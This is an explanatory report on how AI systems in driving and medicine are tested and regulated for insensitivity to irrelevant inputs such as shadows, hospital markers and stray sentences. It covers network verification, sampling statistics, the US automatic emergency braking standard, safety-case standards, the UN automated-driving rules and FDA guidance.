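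Proofs are easier to obtain for networks trained for that purpose, but this training lowers accuracy. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, one such network design was right 83.5% of the time when trained to allow for changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, and 57.2% of the time when trained to allow for 8. Certified accuracy, which counts only answers that are both correct and proved stable, was 66.0% and 35.5% respectively. Even for networks of this kind, the winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

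Verification tools contain errors too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave only one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claimed proof is harder. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

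### Shadows, skin markings and extra sentences

Most certificates cover small changes to pixels. A shadow makes a large change to many pixels, and surgical ink makes a large change to a few. If a certificate has a radius of 1 and colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is enough to leave the radius, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.7. A shadow that darkens 10,000 pixels by 0.3 in each colour value is at a distance of about 52. An extra sentence in a case history isn't a small change in this sense either, because it adds words instead of slightly altering existing numbers.

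For a proof to cover shadows, an engineer has to describe them mathematically. One option is to train a second network to generate the changes from a few variables, then verify the two networks together. The generated camera images in the table use this method. The property tested is that the combined network reports the right distance to the car ahead even when the surroundings vary slightly, which is very close to the insensitivity a driving system needs. The tool refuted this property in 12 of 21 cases and proved it in 8. These results don't apply directly to the perception software in a car, because the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels and the distance-estimating network was part of the image generator's training.

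The proof also covers only changes that the second network can generate, so it doesn't cover the striped shadow of a railing if the network can't produce one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes a method of this kind, recommends that people check whether the generated changes resemble real ones.

The indoor task instead uses real geometry, and software calculates the camera's view from a detailed 3D map. But the permitted camera movement is about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at motorway speed that makes ten decisions a second travels about 3 metres between decisions, 300,000 times as far.

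The closest match for ink or a sticker is a *patch*, an area of the image that may change in any way. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) addresses patches in general. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) mentions patch defences for networks that label every pixel, and notes that competition tasks for such networks have involved fewer than a million parameters. A proof of robustness to patches would cover ink of any colour or shape within the stated area. It must exclude patches over the lesion, since hiding the lesion should change the diagnosis.

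Large networks can usually be given only a weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tested large networks that outline objects in lung images and street scenes by darkening selected pixels. It showed, with a stated confidence, that the output is stable for at least a stated share of such changes. Darkening pixels is closer to a real shadow than the changes used in most of this research, but the guarantee still allows rare failures.

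The sentence task in the table covers medical queries and questions to chatbots. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small classifier then sorts them. The tool draws a box around the numbers for all the rewordings the researchers generated and checks the classifier everywhere inside it. Many points in the box correspond to no possible sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may be harmless. More seriously, the proofs don't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover irrelevant additions, such as a remark about a neighbour's cat, because these are not rewordings.

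If the possible changes are few enough to list, a developer can prove insensitivity without a special tool by testing them all. For example, 20 known hospital markers and 50 places to put them give 1,000 versions of an X-ray. If the diagnosis never changes, this proves that the network is insensitive to those markers in those positions on that X-ray, however large the network is. The 2026 competition also introduced a format that can describe two runs of the same network. In principle, a developer could use it to specify that the diagnosis must be the same with and without a marker for a whole range of X-rays.

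### The rule of three

Tests on a sample can limit how often an input changes the output. Suppose a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if a developer swaps the hospital marker on 300 X-rays and no diagnosis changes, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If one diagnosis does change, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

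The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample, and only if the model's failures on different X-rays are independent. If 30 hospitals supply ten X-rays each, and the model fails on either all or none of each hospital's X-rays, there are effectively 30 trials and the limit is 10%.

Driving requires a lower false-alarm rate, and therefore more testing, because a car makes so many decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours if errors were independent. It would need to make 3 million decisions without a false alarm, which takes 83 hours of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this. The CADET audit examined 81 frames. Even if no irrelevant object had noticeably changed the plan in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the rate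 would have been 3.7% of frames, or one every 2.7 seconds at ten decisions a second.

Errors are not independent, however. A shadow that misleads the car in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. If false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, the same rate of one in a million gives one event every 556 hours instead of every 28. But each event lasts two seconds, which is long enough to brake hard. Counting events per hour instead of errors per frame accounts for this dependence.

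The amount of driving in a test doesn't show how many different places it covered. A car that passes the same façade a thousand times without braking has been tested on only one façade. Cars in a fleet also share software, so a shadow under a particular bridge may affect every car that drives there at five in the afternoon.

### Miles, simulators and chosen scenarios

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to deaths. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did have fatal crashes, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.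 Strictly speaking, a software update that changes the car's behaviour restarts the count.

In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop estimated that this would take about a million miles. The formula gives 1.6 million for the rate of reported crashes, which still supports counting crashes, and Kalra and Paddock themselves wrote that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries. But these figures assume no crashes during the test, and Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles, most too minor to require a report to the authorities.

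False braking is even easier to test. Showing that a car brakes needlessly at most once in 100,000 miles would take 300,000 miles of driving without a false braking event. The same fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in five days, so the mileage required doesn't justify leaving false braking unmeasured.

Missed hazards take much longer to test for than false alarms because hazards are rare, so a test just long enough to measure false alarms will show very little about misses. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once in 10,000 miles, showing that the car misses at most one in 10,000 such pedestrians would take 30,000 encounters, or 300 million miles. Tests of diagnostic systems can also be slow. The rate of confirmed tuberculosis in the Chinese data was 2.9 in 1,000, so finding the 300 cases needed to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% would mean screening about 103,000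 people.

According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, the alternatives to road testing that Kalra and Paddock suggest in their RAND study include simulators, accelerated testing and scenario testing. Scenario testing requires fewer miles because it concentrates on situations likely to cause trouble. Suppose a car meets low sun shining through a railing once in 10,000 miles. If engineers stage 3,000 varied passes and the car never brakes needlessly, the result supports an upper limit of one failure per 1,000 passes, or one per 10 million miles. Engineers would need 30 million miles of ordinary driving to support the same limit.

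This calculation depends on knowing how common the situation is. If the engineers assumed that the railing appears once in 10,000 miles but it appears once in 1,000, the car could brake falsely ten times as often as they calculated. The test passes must also vary in the ways that real ones do. The limit covers only false braking at railings, and even the combined limits for a hundred scenarios don't cover a scenario that wasn't tested.

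Simulators make it easy to run millions of passes, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the simulator. A million simulated drives past a shop window would provide no evidence about the lidar ghosts that CARLA leaves out. Engineers can repeat a sample of the scenarios on a test track and compare the failure rates. If the rates agree, the simulated results deserve more weight, at least for that kind of scenario.

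### From known inputs to unforeseen ones

Developers can feasibly get strong evidence that a system is insensitive to a specific input, such as a particular hospital's marker. They can remove the input and check for proxies, or swap it in a few hundred representative images. Swapping supports a claim such as "changing this marker alters fewer than 1% of diagnoses at hospitals like these". Proving that the marker never alters a diagnosis is harder, unless the marker and all its proxies have been removed.

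For a known family of inputs, such as shadows, ink marks or stray remarks, proofs of insensitivity exist only for simplified versions of the family and mostly for small networks. In practice, the developer has to test a sample from the family, and the result depends on how the sample is chosen. A limit based on typical shadows or remarks is weak evidence about the most misleading ones, such as the targeted distractors of Hong and colleagues.

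Tests that delete chosen inputs or stage chosen scenarios can't cover inputs that nobody has thought of. A system that accepts only a short list of permitted inputs is protected from most of these, but it also misses relevant facts outside the list. A proof that small pixel changes won't alter a system's output holds even when the cause of the change was unforeseen, but few unforeseen changes in real use are that small.

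Random samples of real patients and real roads include unforeseen inputs about as often as they occur in practice, so testing on them finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If some unknown object makes a car brake unnecessarily on one drive in 100,000, a test of 10,000 drives has about a 10% chance of including such an event. If 100,000 customers each make two drives a day, it will happen about twice a day.

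## Requirements and standards for vehicles

A manufacturer that sells cars in the United States certifies for itself that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can test the cars afterwards. Only one of these standards, Standard 127 on automatic emergency braking (AEB), checks whether a car reacts to objects it should ignore. NHTSA issued it in 2024, but new cars don't have to meet it yet. Several voluntary standards and a new United Nations regulation instead require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe wherever it will operate.

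### A steel plate and two parked cars

The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes two tests for false activation of automatic braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test once without manual braking and once with moderate manual braking that starts 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or the vehicles. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration.

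Braking at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of a falling object, slows a car by about 5.5 mph every second. Drivers in the Tesla investigation typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.15 to 0.9 g.

| Speed lost | Within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | Within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.46 g | 0.23 g | 0.15 g |
| 15 mph | 0.68 g | 0.34 g | 0.23 g |
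| 20 mph | 0.91 g | 0.46 g | 0.30 g |

Most of these events would exceed the limit. Even the gentler ones might, because the limit applies to the peak and the table shows averages. If a car brakes at 0.4 g for one second and then coasts for two seconds, it averages only 0.13 g but fails the test. A car that brakes steadily at 0.24 g for three seconds passes, even though it loses about 16 mph.

Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero on additional braking, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It argued that passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and that it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that additional braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

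The Tesla complaints concerned cruise control and driver assistance rather than AEB. The tests could still reveal some similar faults, because testers may leave adaptive cruise control on, but only if a steel plate or a pair of parked cars triggered the braking.

### What the test track leaves out

The standard doesn't allow testing in rain, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. Both false activation tests take place in daylight, and testers may not drive roughly towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The road must be dry and free of large cracks. The car may not pass under a bridge, sign or gantry, and nothing except the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of its path.

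These restrictions make the results repeatable, so a manufacturer can't attribute a failure to the weather. But they also remove many of the inputs that might cause false braking, such as glare from low sun and the sharp shadows that bridges cast across the road. The standard doesn't forbid shadows, and it allows low sun from the side, but a track with nothing overhead and little beside it will have few shadows, so a car that braked at the shadow of every bridge could pass both tests.

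The tests for missed hazards have similar restrictions but cover many more situations. The car has to avoid stopped, slower and braking vehicles, as well as pedestrians who cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, sometimes in the dark. NHTSA can pick any speed within a range, such as 10 to 80 km/h for a stopped vehicle when the driver doesn't brake, whereas the false activation tests use a single speed.

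### Why only two scenarios

NHTSA chose the steel plate because it is a known problem for some sensors. Metal reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly can misidentify a flat plate as a stopped car. The parked cars represent an ordinary city street. The agency described the tests as "by no means comprehensive, nor sufficient to eliminate susceptibility to false activations". It intended them as a minimum that would also prevent old faults from returning in new designs.

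Manufacturers and suppliers objected to the tests. The trade group ASC argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses the two tests were designed to reveal. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the scenarios resembled real driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, argued that testing two scenarios adds cost without indicating how often a car will brake unnecessarily on the road.

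The Alliance's point is statistically correct. By the rule of three, 30 passes over the plate without a false activation would support only an upper limit of about one false activation in ten passes, and only for that plate on that track. But this is an argument for more tests, as NHTSA pointed out when it replied that being unable to test everything does not justify omitting tests altogether.

NHTSA's reasoning for rejecting additional tests is weaker. Porsche suggested using the false activation tests in UN Regulation 152, the international rule on AEB, which include a curved road and a turn. NHTSA agreed that these scenarios were relevant to real driving but left them out because a regulation can't test every situation. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the agency declined two tests that already existed.

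NHTSA also considered replacing the tests with either of two other requirements. One would have made manufacturers keep documents showing that they had followed recognised safety processes to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, and Volkswagen argued that manufacturers can deal with false braking most effectively during development. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict and document every false activation. FCA, the carmaker that owned Chrysler, argued that a standard should cover only how the finished car performs at a test site, regardless of how it was developed.

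The other alternative was a data recorder that would store key information whenever AEB cut the car's speed by more than, for example, 20 km/h. This could have provided some of the evidence missing from the Honda and Volkswagen investigations. Volkswagen replied that judging whether braking was justified usually requires camera images, which most current vehicles can't store. NHTSA dropped both ideas, partly because it can demand documents and existing data during a defect investigation. The Alliance had opposed the tests, the documents and the recorder.

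### Does the standard encourage false braking?

Carmakers' more serious objection was to the collision tests. To avoid touching another vehicle or a pedestrian at high speed, a car must brake early, when it is less certain what will happen. In November 2024, in a second notice with the same title, NHTSA answered petitions to relax the requirement to avoid contact. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may step back after the car has begun to brake. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who emerged from behind parked vehicles. It argued that a driver following the car could not react that fast and would probably hit it from behind.

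NHTSA called these concerns speculative because none of the petitions included data showing that false braking would become more common. The Alliance's simulation showed what might happen after a false activation, but not that the standard would cause more of them. In its cost estimates, the agency assumed that the rate of false activations would stay the same as in current cars. It calculated benefits of 17 to 21 times the costs and concluded that extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh those benefits.

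That conclusion is plausible for the whole fleet, but NHTSA had no data to support its assumption about the rate either. The carmakers' position has some support in theory, since braking earlier on the same evidence produces more false activations. NHTSA expected well-designed systems to avoid this by gathering better evidence. The outcome depends on what manufacturers build, and they hold most of the relevant records.

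The Alliance also argued that it was unfair to require more sensitive systems and then order recalls when those systems brake falsely. It compared the problem to early airbags, which inflated so forcefully that they injured some people. NHTSA replied that those airbags needed that force to meet the standard of the time, whereas no standard requires a car to brake unnecessarily. It considered investigations better suited to false activations because the circumstances vary widely. But an investigation begins after people have bought the cars, and the Honda case was more than four years old when Honda offered its software update.

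### A deadline that may move to 2031

Standard 127 applies to cars built from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The industry challenged it in court, and that case is on hold. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a two-year extension. NHTSA's proposal, published on November 24, 2026, would move the deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date remains the law until the agency adopts a final rule.

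NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay mainly to missed hazards. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks, which neither side could produce in 2024. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

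### Shadows under the voluntary standards

If a manufacturer claims that shadows do not cause its cars to brake, Standard 127 doesn't require any evidence for the claim, but several voluntary standards do.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misinterprets its surroundings. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire or a failed chip. If a camera system has no such fault but classifies a shadow as an obstacle, the resulting hazard falls under ISO 21448. The standard's term for the weakness in the system is "functional insufficiency", and its term for the circumstance that exposes the weakness is "triggering condition". In this example, the insufficiency might be that the system distinguishes poorly between dark surfaces and solid objects, and the triggering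 condition might be a bridge's shadow on pale concrete.

The manufacturer first identifies the hazard, here a rear-end collision after needless braking, and decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts one such collision per 10 million miles and estimates that one false activation in 100 leads to a collision. Its cars may then brake falsely at most once per 100,000 miles, which road tests can check. The manufacturer has to show that shadows cause braking no more often than this limit allows, instead of showing that they never do.

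ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. To test a known hazard such as shadows, engineers would stage shadows of different shapes, at different sun angles and on different road surfaces. To find unknown hazards, they would drive on varied public roads or run simulations with random combinations of conditions. If they find a problem, they can improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also have to keep watching for new triggering conditions after the cars go on sale.

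ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, adds requirements for systems that use AI, and much of it concerns the data. To support the claim that a vehicle does not brake for shadows, the manufacturer would specify which shadows the training and test images must include, and show that they do. Those images should also include real obstacles in shadow, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes under a bridge. Otherwise a network could learn to ignore everything dark, which would reduce false braking but cause collisions. The manufacturer would also analyse the remaining errors, for example by adding and removing shadows in otherwise identical images.

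Neither of these documents sets a universal limit on false braking. The manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

### Building the argument

UL 4600, first published by the US organisation UL in 2020, is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would apply to a robotaxi but not to automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car. Its main requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessor to check the argument.

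A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. The shadow claim might depend on four:

- The camera software seldom reports a shadow as an object.
- The planner seldom brakes for the false reports that remain.
- The tests represent the shadows in the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work.
- None of the measures against false braking makes the vehicle miss real obstacles in shadow.

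If a robotaxi company tested only in a sunny desert city and then expanded to a city with tree-lined streets, the third claim would no longer hold, even though the software had not changed. UL 4600 also requires measurements during use that can show when a claim is false. For example, the company might count how often its vehicles brake hard for no obstacle that a later review of the recording can find. If the count exceeds the limit in the safety case, the company has to revise the argument or the vehicle.

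AMLAS is a method for arguing claims about trained networks, such as the claim about the camera software. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument.

| Stage of AMLAS | Possible evidence for the shadow claim |
|---|---|
| Define the component's role | A description of how the camera network's output can lead to braking |
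| Set safety requirements | A maximum rate of false objects in shadow and of missed real ones |
| Manage the data | Checks that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Train the model | Reasons for the choice of network and training method |
| Verify the model | Results on images that the developers have not used or seen |
| Deploy the model | Tests of the network in the whole car, and monitoring in use |

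Requirements for the network are hard to set because they depend on the rest of the car. At an average of 50 mph, a car takes 2,000 hours to cover 100,000 miles, and at ten images a second its camera software processes 72 million images. If a single false object made the car brake, limiting false braking to once per 100,000 miles would allow the network only one such error in 72 million images. The planner could instead wait until an object had persisted for half a second, which would filter out isolated errors. But errors caused by a shadow tend to persist, and at 80 km/h the car would travel another 11 metres before it began to brake for a real pedestrian. AMLAS requires the developer to state this trade-off in the requirements, but the developer can't use it to determine which choice is right.

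### The United Nations regulation and US plans

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. One version of the rules is a UN Regulation, under which an authority approves a vehicle before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, and it covers cars, buses and trucks. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

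Both versions require the manufacturer to make a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews this case. The manufacturer must also have an audited process for managing safety. It must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A company that relied on simulated shadows would therefore need evidence that they affect the software as real ones do. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance.

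The comparison with a careful driver is useful for irrelevant inputs because it covers both reacting too much and reacting too little. A careful driver doesn't brake hard for a shadow but slows down when low sun hides the road. The comparison doesn't settle how many false activations per mile are too many, since nobody keeps good records of how often people brake unnecessarily. The rules don't cover automatic emergency braking or driver assistance that requires supervision, so they would not have applied to the Teslas, Hondas and Volkswagens that NHTSA investigated.

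In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a UN official includes the United States among the countries that endorsed the regulation. The endorsement doesn't make it US law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country has to implement the global version through its own rule-making process.

US plans for competency standards, which would test how well an automated system drives, are less advanced. In 2020, NHTSA asked for comments on possible standards for sensing, perception, planning and control. One idea was an obstacle course with varied scenarios. No such standard is in force. US law requires safety standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, and two laboratories could not repeatably measure whether a system is "at least as safe as a careful driver". The US could more easily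 require a manufacturer to have a safety case than make compliance depend on the quality of the safety case's argument.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

The results of a fixed test are hard to dispute. NHTSA can take a car from a dealer, drive it toward a steel plate and measure the deceleration, without having to trust the manufacturer or understand its software. Every manufacturer must meet the same limit, and a small regulator can enforce it.

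ASC warned that a manufacturer could program a car to pass false-activation tests, but NHTSA should respond by making the tests less predictable rather than abandoning them. Standard 127 already lets the agency choose any speed within a range for its collision tests, which shows that an objective standard can include variation. NHTSA could likewise use a range of speeds, shadows and sun angles in false-activation tests. This would make it harder to program a car for one exact test, although the tests would still miss triggers that nobody had thought of.

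A safety case can cover far more, including shadows, changes of city and the risk that a remedy hides real obstacles. The manufacturer also knows where its system is weak. But it chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and people who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work.

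The quality of a safety case therefore depends on the people who review it. To check the claim about shadows, a reviewer would need the raw driving data and enough expertise to ask which shadows were missing from it. Outsiders may never see the safety case, since manufacturers often treat such material as confidential, as Tesla did with its crash descriptions.

For irrelevant inputs, regulators have strong reason to use both tests and safety cases, because the two methods have different weaknesses. A test can expose a false claim in a safety case, and regulators can use the safety case to decide what to test next. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already combine the two methods. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the complexity of these systems makes it necessary to supplement tests with the manufacturer's documentation.

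For ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), better records would help more than a full safety case. If manufacturers had to report false activations per million miles for each model and software version, regulators could compare the rates instead of inferring them from complaints. Someone would still have to decide which activations were false, and Volkswagen's objection about storing camera images applies too. A manufacturer could start by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of hard braking events from cars that can store the images.

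## Requirements for medical devices

In the United States, a company usually needs FDA authorisation before it can sell a diagnostic AI device, whereas carmakers certify their own cars. In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews most such devices. Neither system has a standard test for irrelevant inputs comparable to the steel plate test in the US braking standard. The manufacturer proposes its own evidence, and the reviewer decides whether it is enough.

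The FDA's main route to market is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Binding quality rules require manufacturers to validate their designs and to look for hazards both in normal use and when something breaks. These rules cover a wrong diagnosis caused by an irrelevant remark, because it is a hazard of normal use, but they let the manufacturer choose how to test for it.

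### A ruler beside the melanoma

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that a model can learn shortcuts, such as recognising a scanner or a clinic instead of a disease. In one of its examples, the photographs of melanomas include a ruler. In another, one instrument took the images of all the patients with the disease. The guidance calls such features confounders, in the loose sense common in machine learning. It also lists data from other countries as a possible confounder, because patients and medical practice differ.

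If the test photographs contain the same rulers as the training photographs, a model that relies on the rulers scores higher, and its reliance is hard to detect. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Testing at other sites would probably expose reliance on one hospital's marker, but not reliance on a chest drain, because hospitals everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs.

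The draft also recommends processing test data only in ways that match real use. A manufacturer could therefore crop the rulers out of its test photographs only if the finished product also crops them out.

### Subgroups, repeated tests and robustness

A subgroup analysis can expose a shortcut that every hospital shares. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment (such as the brand of camera) and other relevant confounding factors, which could include chest drains. Comparing patients with and without drains exposed such a shortcut in the earlier study of collapsed lungs, but a manufacturer can make this comparison only if it thinks of drains and records which patients have them.

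The subgroups can also be small. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the draft calls for only a reasonable number of patients. If a subgroup contains 30 people with the disease and the device detects all of them, its true miss rate in that subgroup could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

The draft recommends repeatability and reproducibility studies where feasible and appropriate. Repeatability means getting the same result from the same input under the same conditions, while reproducibility means getting it when conditions such as the operator or the machine change. For a language model, repeated runs measure how much the output varies without a distractor, which is the baseline for a distractor test. Repeatability does not show that a model ignores irrelevant inputs, however, because a model that follows a hospital marker every time is also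 perfectly repeatable.

A perturbation test fits better under another recommendation, which is to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". The manufacturer should do this "as appropriate", depending on the risk. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. The cybersecurity section recommends tests with malformed input, which do not cover irrelevant but well-formed text, such as a remark about a neighbour's cat.

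The draft dates from January 7, 2025, and was still not final in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. A final version would give manufacturers a clearer idea of what reviewers expect, but its recommendations would still not be binding.

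### After the sale

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The earlier analyses of the FDA's database found that these reports seldom contain enough detail to identify a shortcut. The draft recommends that the manufacturer actively track the device's performance and possible causes of decline, such as changes in the patients, how common the disease is, or the input data.

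Manufacturers can track a device's inputs without knowing the correct diagnoses, which are needed to measure performance but may arrive months later or not at all. For example, if rulers appeared in 20% of a clinic's photographs last year and appear in 60% now, the manufacturer can check how the device handles rulers before anyone knows which patients have melanoma.

The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. It can require one as a condition of premarket approval, or for a whole type of device through the De Novo route. In September 2025 the agency asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the request set no new expectations.

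### When an update replaces one shortcut with another

A manufacturer that finds a shortcut will want to retrain the model. Significant changes normally require a new FDA submission, but the manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original device. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans for AI devices recommends including a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

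Suppose a pneumonia detector relies on one hospital's marker, and the manufacturer adds films from a second hospital so that the marker no longer predicts pneumonia. The second hospital uses portable scanners mostly to check the position of tubes in patients without pneumonia. The retrained model stops using the marker but learns that portable films are usually negative. The table shows invented results for 1,000 test patients, all with pneumonia.

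| Type of film | Patients | Detected by old version | Detected by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 900 | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| Portable scanner | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 907 (90.7%) |

This update passes if the plan requires only that overall detection not fall, even though the device now misses three times as many cases on portable films. A better plan would also set a limit for each type of scanner and repeat the perturbation tests for shortcuts found earlier. That plan would still miss a new shortcut that matched none of the listed subgroups or tests, so the protocol should include a search for new ones, such as testing the updated model on masked images.

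### Binding rules for one type of device

FDA guidance is a recommendation, and manufacturers can depart from it if they have another way to satisfy the law. The FDA can also set *special controls*, which are legal requirements for a particular type of moderate-risk device. On November 30, 2026, it codified special controls for software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera.

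Special controls can specify a test. A useful test for capsule software would check that bubbles and food residue do not cause false findings, and that the software still finds bleeding partly hidden by them. However, each set of controls covers only one type of device, so controls for capsule software would not address distractors in a written case history.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

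Language models accept so many possible inputs that no manufacturer can test them all. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and, according to the FDA, does not communicate expectations about evidence.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Riskier software would need more evidence, but the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, as the law firm Covington notes in its alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

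The proposed testing is based partly on how doctors qualify. It begins with benchmarks, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises under ten headings. The robustness heading covers repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input and long conversations. A distractor test would fit well there because it would check for errors that the other tests can miss. For example, a model could give the same answer to every paraphrase of a case and still change its diagnosis when the patient mentions a cat with leukaemia.

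Under other headings, a device could fail either by reassuring a patient who needs urgent care or by sending too many people to the emergency department. The tests would apply to the finished device rather than to the language model alone. This matters for irrelevant inputs because other parts of a device can filter out distractors or add them, for example by attaching old reports.

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, so the paper also considers *clinical confirmation*. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the amount of evidence could depend on the device's use and risk, and not every device would need a prospective study. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output. This prevents the output from affecting which patients are counted as having the disease, which can happen with sepsis alerts.

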